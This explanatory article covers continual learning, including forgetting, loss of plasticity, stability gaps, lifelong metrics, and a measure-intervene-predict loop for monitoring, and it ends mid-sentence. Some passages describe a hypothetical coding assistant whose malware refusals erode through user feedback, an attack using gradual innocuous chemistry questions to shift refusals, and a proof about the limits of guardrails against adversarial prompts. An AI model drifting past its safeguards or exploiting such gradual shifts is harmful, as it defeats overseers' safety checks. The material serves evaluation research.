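# Measuring, intervening and predicting: how systems that keep learning are kept reliable

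## Systems that keep learning, how they fail, and the three-step loop

Measuring, intervening and predicting is a way to keep a machine-learning system reliable while it continues to learn. Engineers measure the system's internals, make a change where the measurements suggest a problem, predict what will go wrong next, and later compare the prediction with what happened. They use the result to choose the next change.

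Most machine learning has rarely needed this, because training stops before use. Developers train a system, freeze it, test it and release it. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way of taking in substantial new data, which is to discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together. For a large language model, each retraining may cost millions of dollars in computation.

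In continual learning, a system trains on a stream of data that changes over time and never starts again from scratch. It can fail in ways that a frozen system cannot, and last month's test result came from a system that has since changed.

### A network, a gradient step and a stream of tasks

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, its weights. Suppose the staff of a fruit-packing shed want to know how many weeks a piece of fruit will keep, and build about the smallest network possible. It has two inputs, firmness *f* and roundness *r*, and two weights:

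$$\text{weeks} = \max(0,\; w_1 f + w_2 r)$$

The "max" turns any negative total into 0. Real networks commonly use units of this kind, with thousands or millions of them stacked in layers.

An apple is firm and round (*f* = 1, *r* = 1) and keeps for 4 weeks. With both weights at 0.5, the network predicts 1 week. The loss measures how wrong the prediction is. Here it is the squared error, (1 − 4)² = 9. A gradient step calculates how steeply the loss changes with each weight, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope here is −6 for both weights. With a step size (or learning rate) of 0.1, both weights rise by 0.6, the prediction becomes 2.2 weeks and the loss falls to 3.24. After about twenty steps, both weights reach 2 and the network correctly predicts 4 weeks.

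The staff can save the network at this point as a checkpoint. It should hold the whole internal state, meaning everything that shapes the next output or update: the weights, the optimiser's running averages of past slopes, and any stored examples. *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses "state" in the same broad sense. Apples in autumn, pears in winter and plums in summer make a stream of tasks. A stream can switch sharply between tasks or drift gradually from one to the next.

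### Two different failures

A pear is firm but not round (*f* = 1, *r* = 0) and keeps for 1 week, but the network trained on apples predicts 2 weeks. Training on pears alone lowers *w*₁ from 2 to 1 and leaves *w*₂ unchanged. The network now gives the right answer for pears, but it predicts 3 weeks for apples instead of 4. On a larger scale, this is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones.

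The forgetting was avoidable, since weights of 1 and 3 would fit both kinds of fruit exactly. This makes it different from a conflict between goals. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) separates out the cases where the same observation calls for incompatible actions under different objectives. Extra memory of the old task would not resolve such a conflict.

A common measure of forgetting, which *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) adopts, is the drop from the best accuracy the network ever reached on an old task to its accuracy at the end of training:

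$$F_j = \max_{t} a_{j,t} - a_{j,T}$$

Here $a_{j,t}$ is the accuracy on task *j* at time *t*, and *T* is the final time. The measure is easy to compute but rather blunt. Testing only at the end of each task misses any skill that is lost halfway through a task and regained by its end. A model may also retain information about a task despite a low score. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites findings that retraining just the output layers can recover performance on earlier tasks fairly easily.

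Why should a new task do so much damage, when a large network has so many weights to spare? Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, compared the direction in which new training moves the weights with the directions in which the old task's loss curves upward most sharply. Those sharp directions are very few, so a random movement would almost always miss them. Yet nearly 10% of the updates aligned with the sharpest 0.06% of directions, even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text. For a network that has settled on its old task, they split forgetting into three factors:

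$$\text{rise in old-task loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2\,\rho$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights, and $\rho$ is the average curvature along a random direction. The alignment $\alpha$ equals 1 for a random update and was on the order of 1,000 in Peng and colleagues' experiments. Random updates of the same size would have caused negligible forgetting. They attribute the high alignment to the earlier training, which leaves the weight matrices with few effective directions and steers later updates into those same directions.

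Loss of plasticity makes a network less able to learn new things. Suppose an oversized step on an unusual batch of fruit has driven both weights in the shed's network to −1. The total is negative for both apples and pears, so the network predicts 0, and would still predict 0 if a weight changed slightly. The slope is therefore zero, and gradient steps change nothing, however much fruit arrives. A fresh network with both weights starting at 0.5 would learn either fruit in a few dozen steps.

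*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025), by Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, bases its definition on that comparison: a network has lost plasticity when it can no longer acquire new information as effectively as a freshly initialised network of the same design. They proved that ordinary gradient descent cannot escape from two kinds of trap. The first is the frozen unit just described, and the second is a set of cloned units, which carry the same signal, receive matching corrections and so remain copies of each other. Noise can break the second trap. In their experiments on small networks, one step with noise at 1% of the gradient's size was enough to start the clones drifting apart.

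A network may thus remember every old task perfectly but be unable to learn another, or learn each new task easily but forget the earlier ones. Remedies for one failure can worsen the other. For example, if the staff lock both weights after the apple season, the network never forgets apples but can't learn pears. *FIRE* (2026), a paper on reinitialising networks, notes that strong stability makes a model rigid, while excessive plasticity makes it lose past knowledge.

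Plasticity and stability tend to conflict, but not always. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) covers language models trained with different strengths of weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. The researchers measured plasticity as accuracy on six reasoning tasks after further training, and stability as the change in average accuracy on five older benchmarks. The more plastic models also tended to score higher on the older benchmarks after further training, though some of them had lost more accuracy there than other models. Sanati and colleagues likewise found no linear relation between forgetting and training efficiency, so the learner that forgets least is not necessarily the fastest.

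### The 2024 demonstration

Psychologists noticed loss of plasticity in small networks around 2000, and later studies found hints of it in modern ones, often using only a few tasks. Dohare and colleagues set out to show it directly, using a sequence of tasks long enough for a slow decline to appear. They paired classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so that the network had to learn to tell cats from houses, for example, then stop signs from school buses. A thousand classes yield about half a million pairs. Each task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images, and the network went through the training images 250 times before moving to the next pair. The pairs are about equally hard on average, so a falling score means the network is learning less well.

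Early in the stream, the networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly, but by the 2,000th task their accuracy had fallen badly at every step size tried. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), a preprint by the same researchers, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, reports the fall as a drop from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, where guessing would score 50%. A linear network, which has no hidden layers, also scores about 77%. The researchers reset the output weights at every task change, and a linear network has no other weights, so it started afresh on each task. After 2,000 tasks, the six-layer network therefore had no real advantage over a one-layer network that kept nothing from earlier tasks.

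The comparison with a fresh network of the same design comes from a second experiment, on the image collection CIFAR-100. An 18-layer network began with five classes and received five more at a time until it had all 100. It kept training on the old classes as well, so forgetting was not a factor. More classes make the problem harder for any network, so at each stage Dohare and colleagues also trained a new network from scratch on the same classes. The continually trained network was more accurate at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes. At 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower, about the same loss as from removing a notable algorithmic advance such as batch normalisation.

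Dohare and colleagues concluded that sustained learning needs a random component in addition to gradient descent. They supplied it by continually resetting a few little-used units. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, because a simple penalty on large weights, which adds no randomness, also kept the ImageNet network learning over at least 5,000 tasks.

### When the world changes gradually

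In all these image experiments, the tasks change abruptly. Real change is often slower. For example, the word "sick" gradually came to mean "good" while the old sense stayed in use. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) asked how much of the damage comes from the abruptness.

The harshest test used 5,120 images of handwritten digits with random labels, so the network could only memorise them, and each new task assigned new labels. With abrupt changes, the accuracy of a plain four-layer network on its own training images fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks. The gradual version put 50 intermediate steps in each transition. Over the first half of these steps, the label shifted from the old digit to equal weight on all ten digits, and over the second half it shifted from there to the new digit. For other tasks, the gradual version blended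 the old and new images pixel by pixel, or replaced a growing share of the old examples with new ones.

The network held up better when each transition was split into finer steps. Two stages helped only partly, while steps of 0.02 (fifty per transition) kept accuracy near perfect, with a minor loss after task 35. Fine steps also kept performance stable on a synthetic text task, where abrupt changes caused a clear drop after 12 tasks. In Liu and Mou's explanation, training settles the weights at the bottom of a basin in the loss, and gradient descent can follow the basin if it moves only slightly. Their proof assumes smooth, bowl-shaped basins and small linear shifts, but the loss of a real network is much less regular.

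Abrupt benchmarks therefore probably exaggerate the problem for systems in slowly changing surroundings. But slow change is not a cure. Dohare and colleagues had already trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk over ground whose friction never varied. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. (A robot's data change as its own behaviour changes, even when the ground does not.)

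Language models give evidence closer to current practice. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of each, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle they trained a temporary copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the main training data, and recorded how quickly its loss fell. The ability to learn Vietnamese began to decline after the first cycle in the two smallest models, but only after the seventh in an 83-million-parameter model. It eventually declined in models of every size, and also in models trained on multilingual data that did not change over time. Increasing model size delays the decline, with diminishing returns, and the researchers did not find a single internal signal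 that explained it.

When a network fails thus depends on its size, how abruptly the data stream changes and the training settings. Operators can hardly know the time in advance, so they have reason to monitor the system as it learns.

### The loop, step by step

The loop has three working steps, measure, intervene and predict, plus a check that sends its result back to the start.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What counts as an error |
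|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | A checkpoint and a fixed set of test inputs or a probe task | Diagnostics, such as the share of dormant units or the speed of learning on the probe | The number does not track the condition it stands for, or taking it alters the system |
| Intervene | The diagnostics and a suspected cause | A changed system, a record of the change and an untouched copy | The fault persists, or the repair damages a working skill |
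| Predict | The state after the change and the record of earlier rounds | A statement of which failure will come, by when and how probably | The statement is wrong, or too vague to be wrong |
| Check | The prediction and a later measurement | A hit, a miss or a false alarm, and a correction to the earlier steps | The check uses a different yardstick from the prediction, or skips the cases without an alarm |

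An invented example from the packing shed shows how the three steps connect. The network has grown to 100 units. After the plum season, the staff run a fixed tray of fruit through it and find that 12 units give 0 for every piece, up from 4 a season earlier. They suspect that these dormant units are slowing the network's learning, so they save a copy of the network and then give the 12 units in the original fresh starting weights. Before the cherries arrive, they predict in writing that the untouched copy will need more than twice as many gradient steps as the repaired network to learn cherries, and that the repaired network will still judge plums as well as before.

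Then the staff train both networks on the same cherries and compare the results. If the repaired network learns faster and still performs well on plums, they have some reason to trust the count of dormant units as a warning sign. If both learn equally fast, either the dormant units were harmless or something else is slowing both networks, and the next round should start with a different diagnostic. If the repaired network no longer performs well on plums, the repair has caused forgetting. Without the untouched copy the staff could tell very little, because a successful repair removes the failure that would have shown it was needed.

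The Vietnamese test is an example of careful measurement because discarding the trained copy kept the probe out of the main stream. The same study also gives a rule for forecasting the onset of a model's decline from its size. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) addresses the separate question of whether internal numbers can support forecasts of this kind, and does so theoretically.

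### Where the loop comes from

The oldest ancestor of the three-step loop is feedback control. Millstones tend to separate as they turn faster, which spoils the flour, and Bissell's *history of automatic control* describes eighteenth-century devices that sensed the speed and pressed the stones back together. Some used a centrifugal pendulum, as the steam engine's governor later did. The *Introduction* of FBSwiki, the companion to a control textbook by Åström and Murray, calls such a system closed loop because its parts influence each other in a cycle. If the cycle is broken, the system is open loop. The basic cycle is sensing, computation and actuation. Control engineers have long known that badly designed feedback can make a stable system unstable and can feed sensor noise into the machine. A training loop that resets units after every small change in a diagnostic runs both risks.

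The three-step loop has a second ancestor in software engineering. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) proposed that computer systems should manage themselves by repeatedly monitoring, analysing, planning and executing, using a shared store of knowledge. In one of its examples, a system installs an upgrade of five modules and tests the result. When the tests find faulty output in three modules minutes later, the system immediately returns to its old version, and a diagnostic program uses the log files to identify which of the three caused the fault.

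*Towards Better Adaptive Systems by Combining MAPE, Control Theory, and Machine Learning* (Weyns, Litoiu and colleagues, 2021) compares the two traditions. Classical control is good at holding a quantity at a set value despite disturbances, provided the link between action and effect is fairly simple. The software cycle, known as MAPE, suits structural changes and competing goals, such as high speed and low cost. A network that keeps learning presents both kinds of problem. Adjusting its learning rate resembles turning a valve, while resetting part of a layer is closer to replacing a module, and retaining old skills competes with learning new ones.

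Both traditions also use prediction. Some controllers extrapolate the current error, and the models in a MAPE system may forecast how a new configuration will perform. The loop in this article records the forecast as a separate statement and scores it.

"Measure, intervene and predict" describes this practice. It is not the name of a single published method, and it has no single founder. Researchers have built similar loops under other names. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a loop that locates a model's weakness in mathematics, changes the mix of training data accordingly, tests that single change under controlled conditions and traces the result back to the original weakness. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes evaluation run as a continuing control system, whose operators retired some of their metrics and withdrew conclusions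 when later rounds contradicted them.

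## What a one-off benchmark leaves unmeasured

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. Developers usually run it on a finished model, publish the score, and treat that score as describing the model until the next version comes out. This is mostly fair for a frozen model. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out, evaluators are then testing the same model that people use.

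The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware. Some users push back on refusals, most of them for honest reasons, such as testing their own company's security. Over thousands of conversations, the updates make refusals rarer, although nobody has attacked the system. The safety report then no longer describes the model in use. In January 2026, the essay described continual learning at scale as still some way off for the leading models.

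The loop of measuring, intervening and predicting differs from a one-off benchmark on four points.

| | One-off benchmark | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators measure | Answers to a fixed set of questions | Answers, the internal state, and how a copy responds to further training |
| When they measure it | Once, on one checkpoint | Repeatedly, before and after each change |
| What claim follows | "This checkpoint scored 82% on these questions" | "Accuracy on this skill will fall below 75% within two updates" |
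| What happens after a bad result | Developers delay the release or train another version, and the test is over | The result shapes the next intervention, and a wrong forecast counts against the diagnostic behind it |

*Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) tracked a language model's benchmark scores through pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The scores often changed direction from one checkpoint to another, even late in training, so a published score depends partly on which checkpoint the developers happened to test. Combining several checkpoints reduced these fluctuations.

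The claims also fail in different ways. A benchmark score describes a system only at the time of the test, so readers who apply it to next month assume the system will not change.

A loop still needs benchmarks, such as the packing shed's fixed tray of fruit. Running the same tray after every season shows whether an old skill has got worse. The Alan Turing Institute's *Continual Learning Stability Testing* describes this use, for example to check that a fraud detector trained on new scams still catches the old ones. Engineers also need benchmark scores to judge a diagnostic, since a count of dormant units is of little use unless it predicts a score that somebody cares about. But the operator has to keep test data for every earlier task and rerun the full set after each update, so the work grows with the system's age and the frequency of updates. And if the system learns from everything it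 sees, the test can become training data unless the evaluators pause learning or test a copy.

### Same answers, different learners

Repeating a benchmark wouldn't help with a difference that the answers do not contain. Take a network with one hidden unit and two weights:

$$f(x) = v \cdot \text{ReLU}(w x)$$

ReLU is the max(0, ·) function from the packing shed's network. Network A has *w* = 1 and *v* = 1, and network B has *w* = 2 and *v* = 0.5. The two weights multiply to 1 in each network, so both output *x* for every positive input and 0 for every other input. Since their outputs always match, no list of questions can distinguish them.

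Network C, with weights of 10 and 0.1, gives the same answers as A and B before training. We then train each network for one step on a single example, with *x* = 1, a target of 0, a loss of *f*²/2 and a learning rate of 0.1. At this input, the slope of the loss is *f·v* for the weight *w* and *f·w* for the weight *v*, so each weight's slope depends on the size of the other weight.

| | A | B | C |
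|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (*w*, *v*) before | 1, 1 | 2, 0.5 | 10, 0.1 |
| Output before | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slopes for *w* and *v* | 1, 1 | 0.5, 2 | 0.1, 10 |
| Weights after one step | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.95, 0.3 | 9.99, −0.9 |
| Output after one step | 0.81 | 0.585 | −8.991 |

B moves about twice as far towards the target as A. C overshoots so badly that its loss rises from 0.5 to about 40. Multiplying out the updated weights shows why:

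$$f_{\text{new}} = 1 - 0.1\,(w^2 + v^2) + 0.01$$

The sum *w*² + *v*² is 2 for A, 4.25 for B and just over 100 for C. It doesn't affect the present output, but it determines the response to the next update. If the old task required an output of 1, the sum also determines how much of the old skill is lost in a single step, which is 19% for A and 41.5% for B.

Larger ReLU networks allow the same trade at every hidden unit, because doubling the weights that lead into a unit and halving those that lead out leaves every answer unchanged. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that no test of a model's inputs and outputs, even with unlimited queries, can certify that the model will still behave acceptably after a single training update. This limit does not apply to evaluators with access to the weights, who can examine them directly or train a copy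 for one step and check its behavior.

### Skills that vanish between tests

The usual measures of forgetting compare accuracies taken at the end of each task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, instead tested networks after every update. When a new task began, accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply, then partly recovered before the task ended. They called this the stability gap. Researchers had missed it because they tested only at the end of each task, after the partial recovery.

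In their main example, a network learned 100 classes of photographs in 20 tasks. It used experience replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the new training data. The standard score, average accuracy after the last task, was 32.9%. De Lange and colleagues added a measure of the worst moment:

$$\text{min-ACC} = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\; \min_{t_i < n \le t} A(E_i, f_n)$$

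Here $A(E_i, f_n)$ is the accuracy on task *i* after update *n*, $t_i$ is the update at which training on task *i* ended, *t* is the present update and *k* is the number of tasks so far. The formula takes the network's lowest accuracy on each old task after training on that task ended, then averages these minimums. The average minimum was 0.5%, which is worse than guessing among 100 classes. Worst-case accuracy, which also counts the newest task and weights all tasks equally, was 4.1%. When the network was tested only every 1,000 updates, the average minimum was 3.6%, because the less frequent tests missed the lowest accuracies.

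The gap also appeared with several other methods designed to prevent forgetting, and it widened when successive tasks were less similar. The gap matters for any system that answers questions while it trains. De Lange and colleagues add that someone who controls part of the data stream could deliberately cause such a drop.

Later work ruled out a shortage of old data as the explanation. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2024) found that the temporary drop in performance on earlier tasks persists even when training minimises the exact combined loss over all tasks so far. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) extended the finding to systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. Their agents balanced a pole on a cart in three tasks that had the same physics and rewards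 and differed only in how the sensor readings were encoded. Each agent kept training on all the tasks it had met, and the researchers tested it every 15 steps early in each task. All four algorithms, run 50 times each, showed a sharp drop on an earlier task after at least one task switch.

Pusch and colleagues then tested networks along a straight line through weight space from the checkpoint before a switch to the checkpoint after it. For two of the algorithms, performance on the first task stayed high along nearly the whole line, so a safe path existed, but training had taken a different one.

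That suggests changing how the network moves from one task to the next, and several recent methods try to do this. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gradually raises the weight of the new task's examples from zero, which substantially reduced the drop. This result fits Liu and Mou's finding that networks cope better with gradual change. *STABLE* (2026) describes an optimiser that pulls the network's weights back more strongly just after a task switch.

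It is less clear whether closing the gap also reduces lasting forgetting. *STABLE* reports much better retention and treats instability at the switch as a major source of forgetting. But *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) reports smaller gaps with no improvement in final performance. That study kept all the old data in training, so the networks may have had little lasting forgetting to prevent.

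In language models, the dip can persist. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) reports that models trained further on a new language rapidly lost some of their ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, and had difficulty regaining it. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, still describes the stability gap as lacking a good theoretical explanation.

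### Scores for a whole lifetime

The US defence research agency DARPA had faced a broader version of the measurement problem since 2018, when it began its Lifelong Learning Machines programme. Five teams built systems for simulated household robots, drones, road vehicles, open-world exploration and the strategy game StarCraft II. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes how the programme compared progress across these settings. Each system alternated between learning and testing, and five metrics summarised its "lifetime".

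| Metric | What it compares | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | Later scores on a task, minus the score when the system first learned it | 0 |
| Forward transfer | Score on an unlearned task after learning another task, divided by the score before | 1 |
| Backward transfer | Score on a known task after learning another task, divided by the score before | 1 |
| Relative performance | The system against an expert trained on that one task | 1 |
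| Sample efficiency | How fast and how far the system learns, against the same expert | 1 |

A system showed lifelong learning on a metric if it reached the threshold for that metric. Across 18 configurations, the systems met a little over half of the thresholds. (Baker and colleagues give 52 of 90 in their text and 45 of 85 in a table caption.) Only 3 configurations passed on performance maintenance, compared with 13 on forward transfer, so retaining old skills was much harder than using earlier learning to help with new ones.

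The metrics were most useful when a team acted on them. The household-robot team expected that rewarding curiosity would help its system reuse knowledge, but the system forgot badly, with a maintenance score of −60.1. The team switched to a method designed to limit forgetting, and the score rose to −14.0 and later, after tuning, to 4.4, though the runs varied widely.

The driving team came closer to the full loop of measuring, intervening and predicting. It suspected that its system was protecting half-learned skills too firmly when tasks alternated in short blocks, and predicted that loosening the protection would help. Cutting the protection to a tenth raised relative performance by about 30%, and maintenance rose from −2.73 to 0.26, a change just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. But sample efficiency fell by about half, which a single overall score could have hidden.

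One metric, "performance recovery", was meant to show whether a system recovered faster from each successive disruption, but it failed outright. Some systems never recovered, and the others' rewards were so noisy that the evaluators couldn't tell when recovery had happened. Baker and colleagues advise against metrics that assume an ideal learning curve or measure the trend of an already noisy quantity. They found that comparing a system with a single-task expert was the most robust measure.

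Recent benchmarks apply similar ideas to language-model agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Most of these agents have frozen weights and learn by storing notes, past interactions or reusable procedures. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that reordering the same tasks can change which agent ranks higher. It then used sequences in which one probe task returned every 6 to 12 tasks. The agents never stored anything from the probe, so their score on it could change only through what they had learned from other tasks.

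Each sequence began with the probe, then five tasks chosen to help with it, then the probe again. About 100 more tasks followed, mostly helpful in some sequences and mostly interfering in others. On coding tasks with mostly interfering histories, the agent HippoRAG-v2 had the best forward transfer of the eight agents, averaging 7 points above its cold-start score. Its other scores imply that the five helpful tasks had raised its score by about 17 points and that it later lost about 10 of them. An evaluator who compared only the cold-start score with the later average would have reported an improvement and missed the later loss. Four of the eight agents did worse on coding than the same model with no memory, under both kinds of history.

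*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains 120 professional tasks, each with five linked levels, and an agent must pass one level to unlock the next. The best of 17 tested systems cleared 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Feedback and a second attempt after a failure raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Revising failed work is easier than applying its lesson to a new assignment, so that gain is weak evidence of lasting learning. Asawa (2026) similarly argues in *Beyond Static Intelligence* that benchmarks made of independent tasks measure static capability. His benchmark includes repeated queries to an unfamiliar database whose structure later changes.

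### Evaluating the path instead of the starting point

All of these tests run a system through a few prepared sequences. A deployed system that learns from its users will follow a different sequence for every user, and most of those sequences have not happened yet. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) proposes evaluating the range of paths a system can take and forecasting the one it is on.

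They write the system's output to a question *x* as a draw from a probability distribution that also depends on an internal state:

$$y \sim p(\,\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\, x)$$

The state $z_{s,t}$ is the one reached after turn *t* of session *s*, where a session is one continuous conversation or job. Each input, output and piece of feedback can change it. In a frozen system the state always equals its starting value, so the same question always has the same distribution of answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels of continual learning by where the change is stored:

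- **In context:** the system adapts during a session and loses the adaptation when the session ends.
- **In storage:** the system writes to an external memory that lasts across sessions, while its weights stay fixed.
- **In parameters:** the system's own weights or structure change during use.

Products already use the first two levels widely, while the third is mostly found in research. The Oxford Martin essay reserves the term "continual learning" for changed weights, because an operator can delete a harmful document from storage but has no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That is a good reason to worry more about the third level, but the broader definition is more useful for evaluation, since stored notes can also make last month's test result out of date.

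The full state is too large to compare across systems, so Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise it as a behavioural profile of capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as refusing certain requests). To map the profiles that a system could reach, evaluators would run many copies through long series of sessions in a sandbox, a closed test environment. Some inputs would come from a script and some from simulated users who react to the system's answers. In other runs the system would choose its own next step. Because a benchmark measures the system only at one moment, the evaluators would pause learning at regular intervals to run ordinary benchmarks and try to provoke bad behaviour.

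The recorded paths become training data for a predictive monitor. Each training example pairs a state and the interactions that followed it with the profile that evaluators measured later. The trained monitor would forecast a deployed copy's later profile, give a probability, and warn when the path becomes hard to predict. Such forecasts might fail if the system behaves chaotically or can settle into several separate states. Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning after a warning. They have not built the full setup. Their one working example of a monitor covers only the first level and comes from other researchers, who used a statistical model to predict a language model's behaviour as evidence accumulated in its prompt.

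Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that testing after every learning step, as researchers do in traditional online learning, works for a system with a few well-defined tasks but not for a general-purpose system that learns separately from each of its users. Developers already explore possible behaviours before release by fine-tuning models and trying to provoke failures. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this has a similar aim to their own proposal, but object that it ignores the particular experiences a deployed copy will have. They also concede that pessimists may be right that no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple resting states, and say that only experiments of the kind they propose could settle the question.

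The most practical objection is that existing monitors, such as output filters, are enough. Pacchiardi and colleagues would keep the filters to catch plainly harmful outputs. But developers tune them on the released checkpoint, and a system that keeps learning can acquire abilities that the filters miss or catch too late. For example, an attacker might send a long series of innocent-looking chemistry questions, each slightly shifting what the system refuses. This reply is persuasive if the filters never change, but less so if operators keep testing and updating them.

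### What the NIST proof covers

In June 2026 NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced that one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, had produced a mathematical proof about filters of this kind. According to the announcement, no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to get round a model's rules. What Vassilev formally proved is narrower than the announcement suggests.

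Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers a policy Π that blocks certain prompts, and a checker *C* that returns 1 only if a statement *T* is true and *p* is a proof of it that the checker can verify. The main theorem is that for any such checker there is a true statement $T_\Pi$ with

$$C_\Pi(T_\Pi,\, p) \neq 1 \quad \text{for every } p$$

The statement used in the proof is "every algorithm that outputs *x* is of length > *n*", where *x* is a blocked prompt. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, because anyone can lengthen one with harmless text, but only finitely many programs of length *n* or less, so the statement must be true of some blocked prompts. If the checker could verify one such case, a short program could search through all blocked prompts and all proofs until it found the verified case, then print that prompt. The program's length grows only with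 the logarithm of *n*, so for large *n* it is shorter than *n*, which contradicts the verified statement. The argument adapts a known form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and a second theorem extends it to prompts of limited length.

The truth that the checker misses is about the length of computer programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful or gets past the filter. The theorem would apply even to a guardrail that blocked every prompt, though nothing would get past it. The claim that "some prompt will always get through" therefore needs further support. Vassilev supports it with the ambiguity of human language, which gives attackers endless ways to disguise a request, and the high success rate of recent attacks. Those are good practical reasons to distrust a fixed filter, but they are not part of the proof.

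The theorem applies equally to frozen models, so it isn't specific to models that learn. It connects to the loop through NIST's advice, which is to search constantly for new attacks, update the guardrails after each discovery, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding the next weakness take more resources than attackers have.

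## Measuring the internal state of a network

A diagnostic is a number computed from a network's internal state and meant to indicate health or coming failure. One example is the sum of squared weights, which distinguished networks A, B and C when their answers could not. Some diagnostics need only the weights or a batch of inputs, while others need labels, the correct answers for those inputs, which may arrive late. In the packing shed, for example, the label is how long a plum keeps, which nobody knows until the plum has gone off.

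### Diagnostics that need no labels

The cheapest diagnostic is the weight norm, the overall size of a layer's weights:

$$\lVert W\rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

Taken over both weights, it is about 1.4 for network A and 10 for network C. Growth in this value is the warning sign. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained several designs on images whose labels they repeatedly re-randomised. In every design, the weights grew as plasticity fell. Large weights tend to go with a sharply curved loss. They can also saturate some components, so that an update of a given size changes the output less.

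A small norm doesn't prove that a network is healthy, though. No gradient reaches a dead unit's weights, so they stop growing. If weight decay is used, they shrink, as *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) points out, because nothing opposes the decay. The norm can therefore fall because units have died. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained 128 agents on simple decision tasks and found that larger weights were associated with greater plasticity loss when the agents saw photographs, but with slightly less when they saw handwritten digits.

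A more direct way to find idle units is to run a batch of inputs through the network and look at the activations. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide each unit's average activation by the average for its layer:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_k(x)|}$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the activation of unit *i* on input *x*, and *H* is the number of units in the layer. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. Suppose three units have mean activations of 0.02, 1.00 and 1.98. The layer's average is 1, so each unit's score equals its mean activation. The first unit is dormant at a threshold of 0.025. *Load Balancing Neurons* uses a threshold of 0.01, at which none of the three is dormant. Sokar and colleagues used thresholds of 0, 0.025 and 0.1 for different purposes,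 so a count of dormant units means little without its threshold.

Their text describes the scores as summing to 1 within a layer, but the formula makes them average 1. Anyone who reimplements the measure from the text will get a very different count. In a layer of 100 units, scores that sum to 1 average 0.01, so a threshold of 0.025 would flag most of the units in a healthy layer.

Low-scoring units seem to be idle. When Sokar and colleagues removed them from networks learning to play Atari games, performance did not suffer. But the score reflects only the size of the activation. A ReLU unit whose input is always positive scores well, even though it only passes on a weighted sum, as a linear unit would. Lyle and colleagues call these "zombie units" in their 2024 paper. They can be identified by their firing rate, the fraction of inputs for which a unit is active, which is always 100%. *Vision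 Transformers that Never Stop Learning* (2026) averages the firing rates in each layer to get a "fraction of active units", and some training methods control firing rates directly.

Units can also be busy but redundant. Write a layer's activations as a table, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. The table's singular values, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, measure how far the data extend along each of its independent directions. The effective rank turns them into shares and takes the exponential of their entropy:

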